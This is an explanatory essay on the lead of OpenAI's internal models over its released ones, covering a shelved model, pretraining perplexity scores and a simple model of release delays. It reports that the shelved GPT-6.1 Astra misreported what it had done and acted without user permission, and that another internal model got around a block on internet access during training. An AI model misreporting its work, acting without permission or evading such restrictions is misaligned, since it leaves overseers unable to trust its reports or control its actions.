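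OpenAI had planned to put the second version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and Codex in October, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, it did so because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

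The episode supports the claim that safety concerns hold models back, but OpenAI rejected this model for its behaviour, not for being too capable. It shows that OpenAI had a model the public could not use, but without published scores it does not establish how capable the model was. OpenAI still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, so the decision did not delay the whole generation.

Mint also mentions a separate internal model that got around a block on internet access during training on 20 September. OpenAI therefore had at least two unreleased models at once, so anyone giving a single figure for its internal lead would have to specify which model they meant.

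GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days after news of the cancellation. If it is at least as good as the shelved version, customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer than OpenAI had planned, depending on when in October the shelved version would have launched. The new model scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line. This was a real gain for the public and evidence against the idea that companies had already stopped releasing powerful models. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity but still sold it, with more monitoring and stricter filters. The release ended OpenAI's lead in access to that one model but did not show what else the company had in-house.

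### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Five days later, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which comes closer to a measurement. It gives scores for how well OpenAI's models, after pretraining, predict internal code that the company kept out of training.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*. Over *N* tokens, the log-perplexity is:

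*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

A lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−*L*) is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
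| An OpenAI model that solved open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, puts MAI-2 Base in the same range as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it had OpenAI's permission to use the test data and divides text into tokens the same way OpenAI does. He says scores from different companies are generally not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

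OpenAI also published a graph that thezvi reads as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. The graph is better evidence of a lead in ability than anything Sottiaux or Mills's sources offered, because it puts OpenAI's released and unreleased models on one scale. However, OpenAI made the measurement itself, on code that outsiders cannot see.

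The lead does not convert into months, however, because models with similar scores can be years apart in what they can do. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from post-training and from teaching models to reason, neither of which this score captures. PYMNTS reports that, according to Google DeepMind researchers, a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate.

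Some of the similarity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may also be misleading, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens when it introduced GPT-4o. Suppose the old method splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the negative logarithms add up to 910, which gives a score of 0.91. If a new method splits the same file into 950 tokens and the model predicts the file exactly as well, the score becomes:

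910 ÷ 950 ≈ 0.96

The model looks worse even though its predictions have not changed. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for this. Dividing by file size instead of the number of tokens would avoid the problem, and Suleyman suggests companies may need to do this. Recent OpenAI models that share one method are easier to compare, so the problem matters less for the gap between GPT-6.2 and its successor.

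Pachocki writes that the scores improved much faster in 2026. He attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI doing the research, though AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He also wants companies to agree on a score that nobody will pass until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI. Such a limit would hold back internal models and give public ones time to catch up, whereas slowing releases would widen the gap.

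### How slower releases widen the gap

Suppose a company's internal models improve steadily by 15 points a year on some index, or 1.25 points a month. The company releases each model *d* months after finishing it and leaves *T* months between releases. On release day, the public is *d* months behind the internal frontier. Just before the next release, it is *d* + *T* months behind, so the average lead is *d* + *T*/2 months.

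| | Points gained per year | Delay before release (*d*) | Time between releases (*T*) | Average lead in time | Average lead in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 15 | 2 months | 3 months | 3.5 months | 4.4 points |
| Slower releases | 15 | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months | 8.75 points |
| Faster research | 30 | 2 months | 3 months | 3.5 months | 8.75 points |

If a company waits twice as long to release its models, the gap in points between its internal and public models doubles, even if its research is no faster. Doubling the speed of research produces the same gap without changing the wait. An employee who notices that internal models are twice as far ahead could be seeing either change. Both may have happened in 2026, since OpenAI told Mills that its safety rules could slow releases, and Pachocki reported faster progress in pretraining.

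The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gives a rough idea of the effect. If OpenAI had released it on 15 October, customers would have waited 42 days for a successor to GPT-6 Astra instead of 75. At 15 points a year, internal models gain about 1.7 points in 42 days and 3.1 in 75. The shelving alone would have added about 1.4 points to the gap at its widest, nearly as much as Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the index.

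A pause in training can narrow the gap between internal and released models, because the internal frontier stays roughly where it is while the company can still release models. After the incident on 20 September, for example, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped using them with tools, until it had added precautions.

The date of a claim also matters, because the gap is smallest just after a release. Mills's report appeared a week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out. If the sources at OpenAI were already taking that model into account, the company's internal models were further ahead than the usual wait between releases would explain. If they spoke to Mills before the launch, some of the capabilities they described may already have been released by the time the article appeared.
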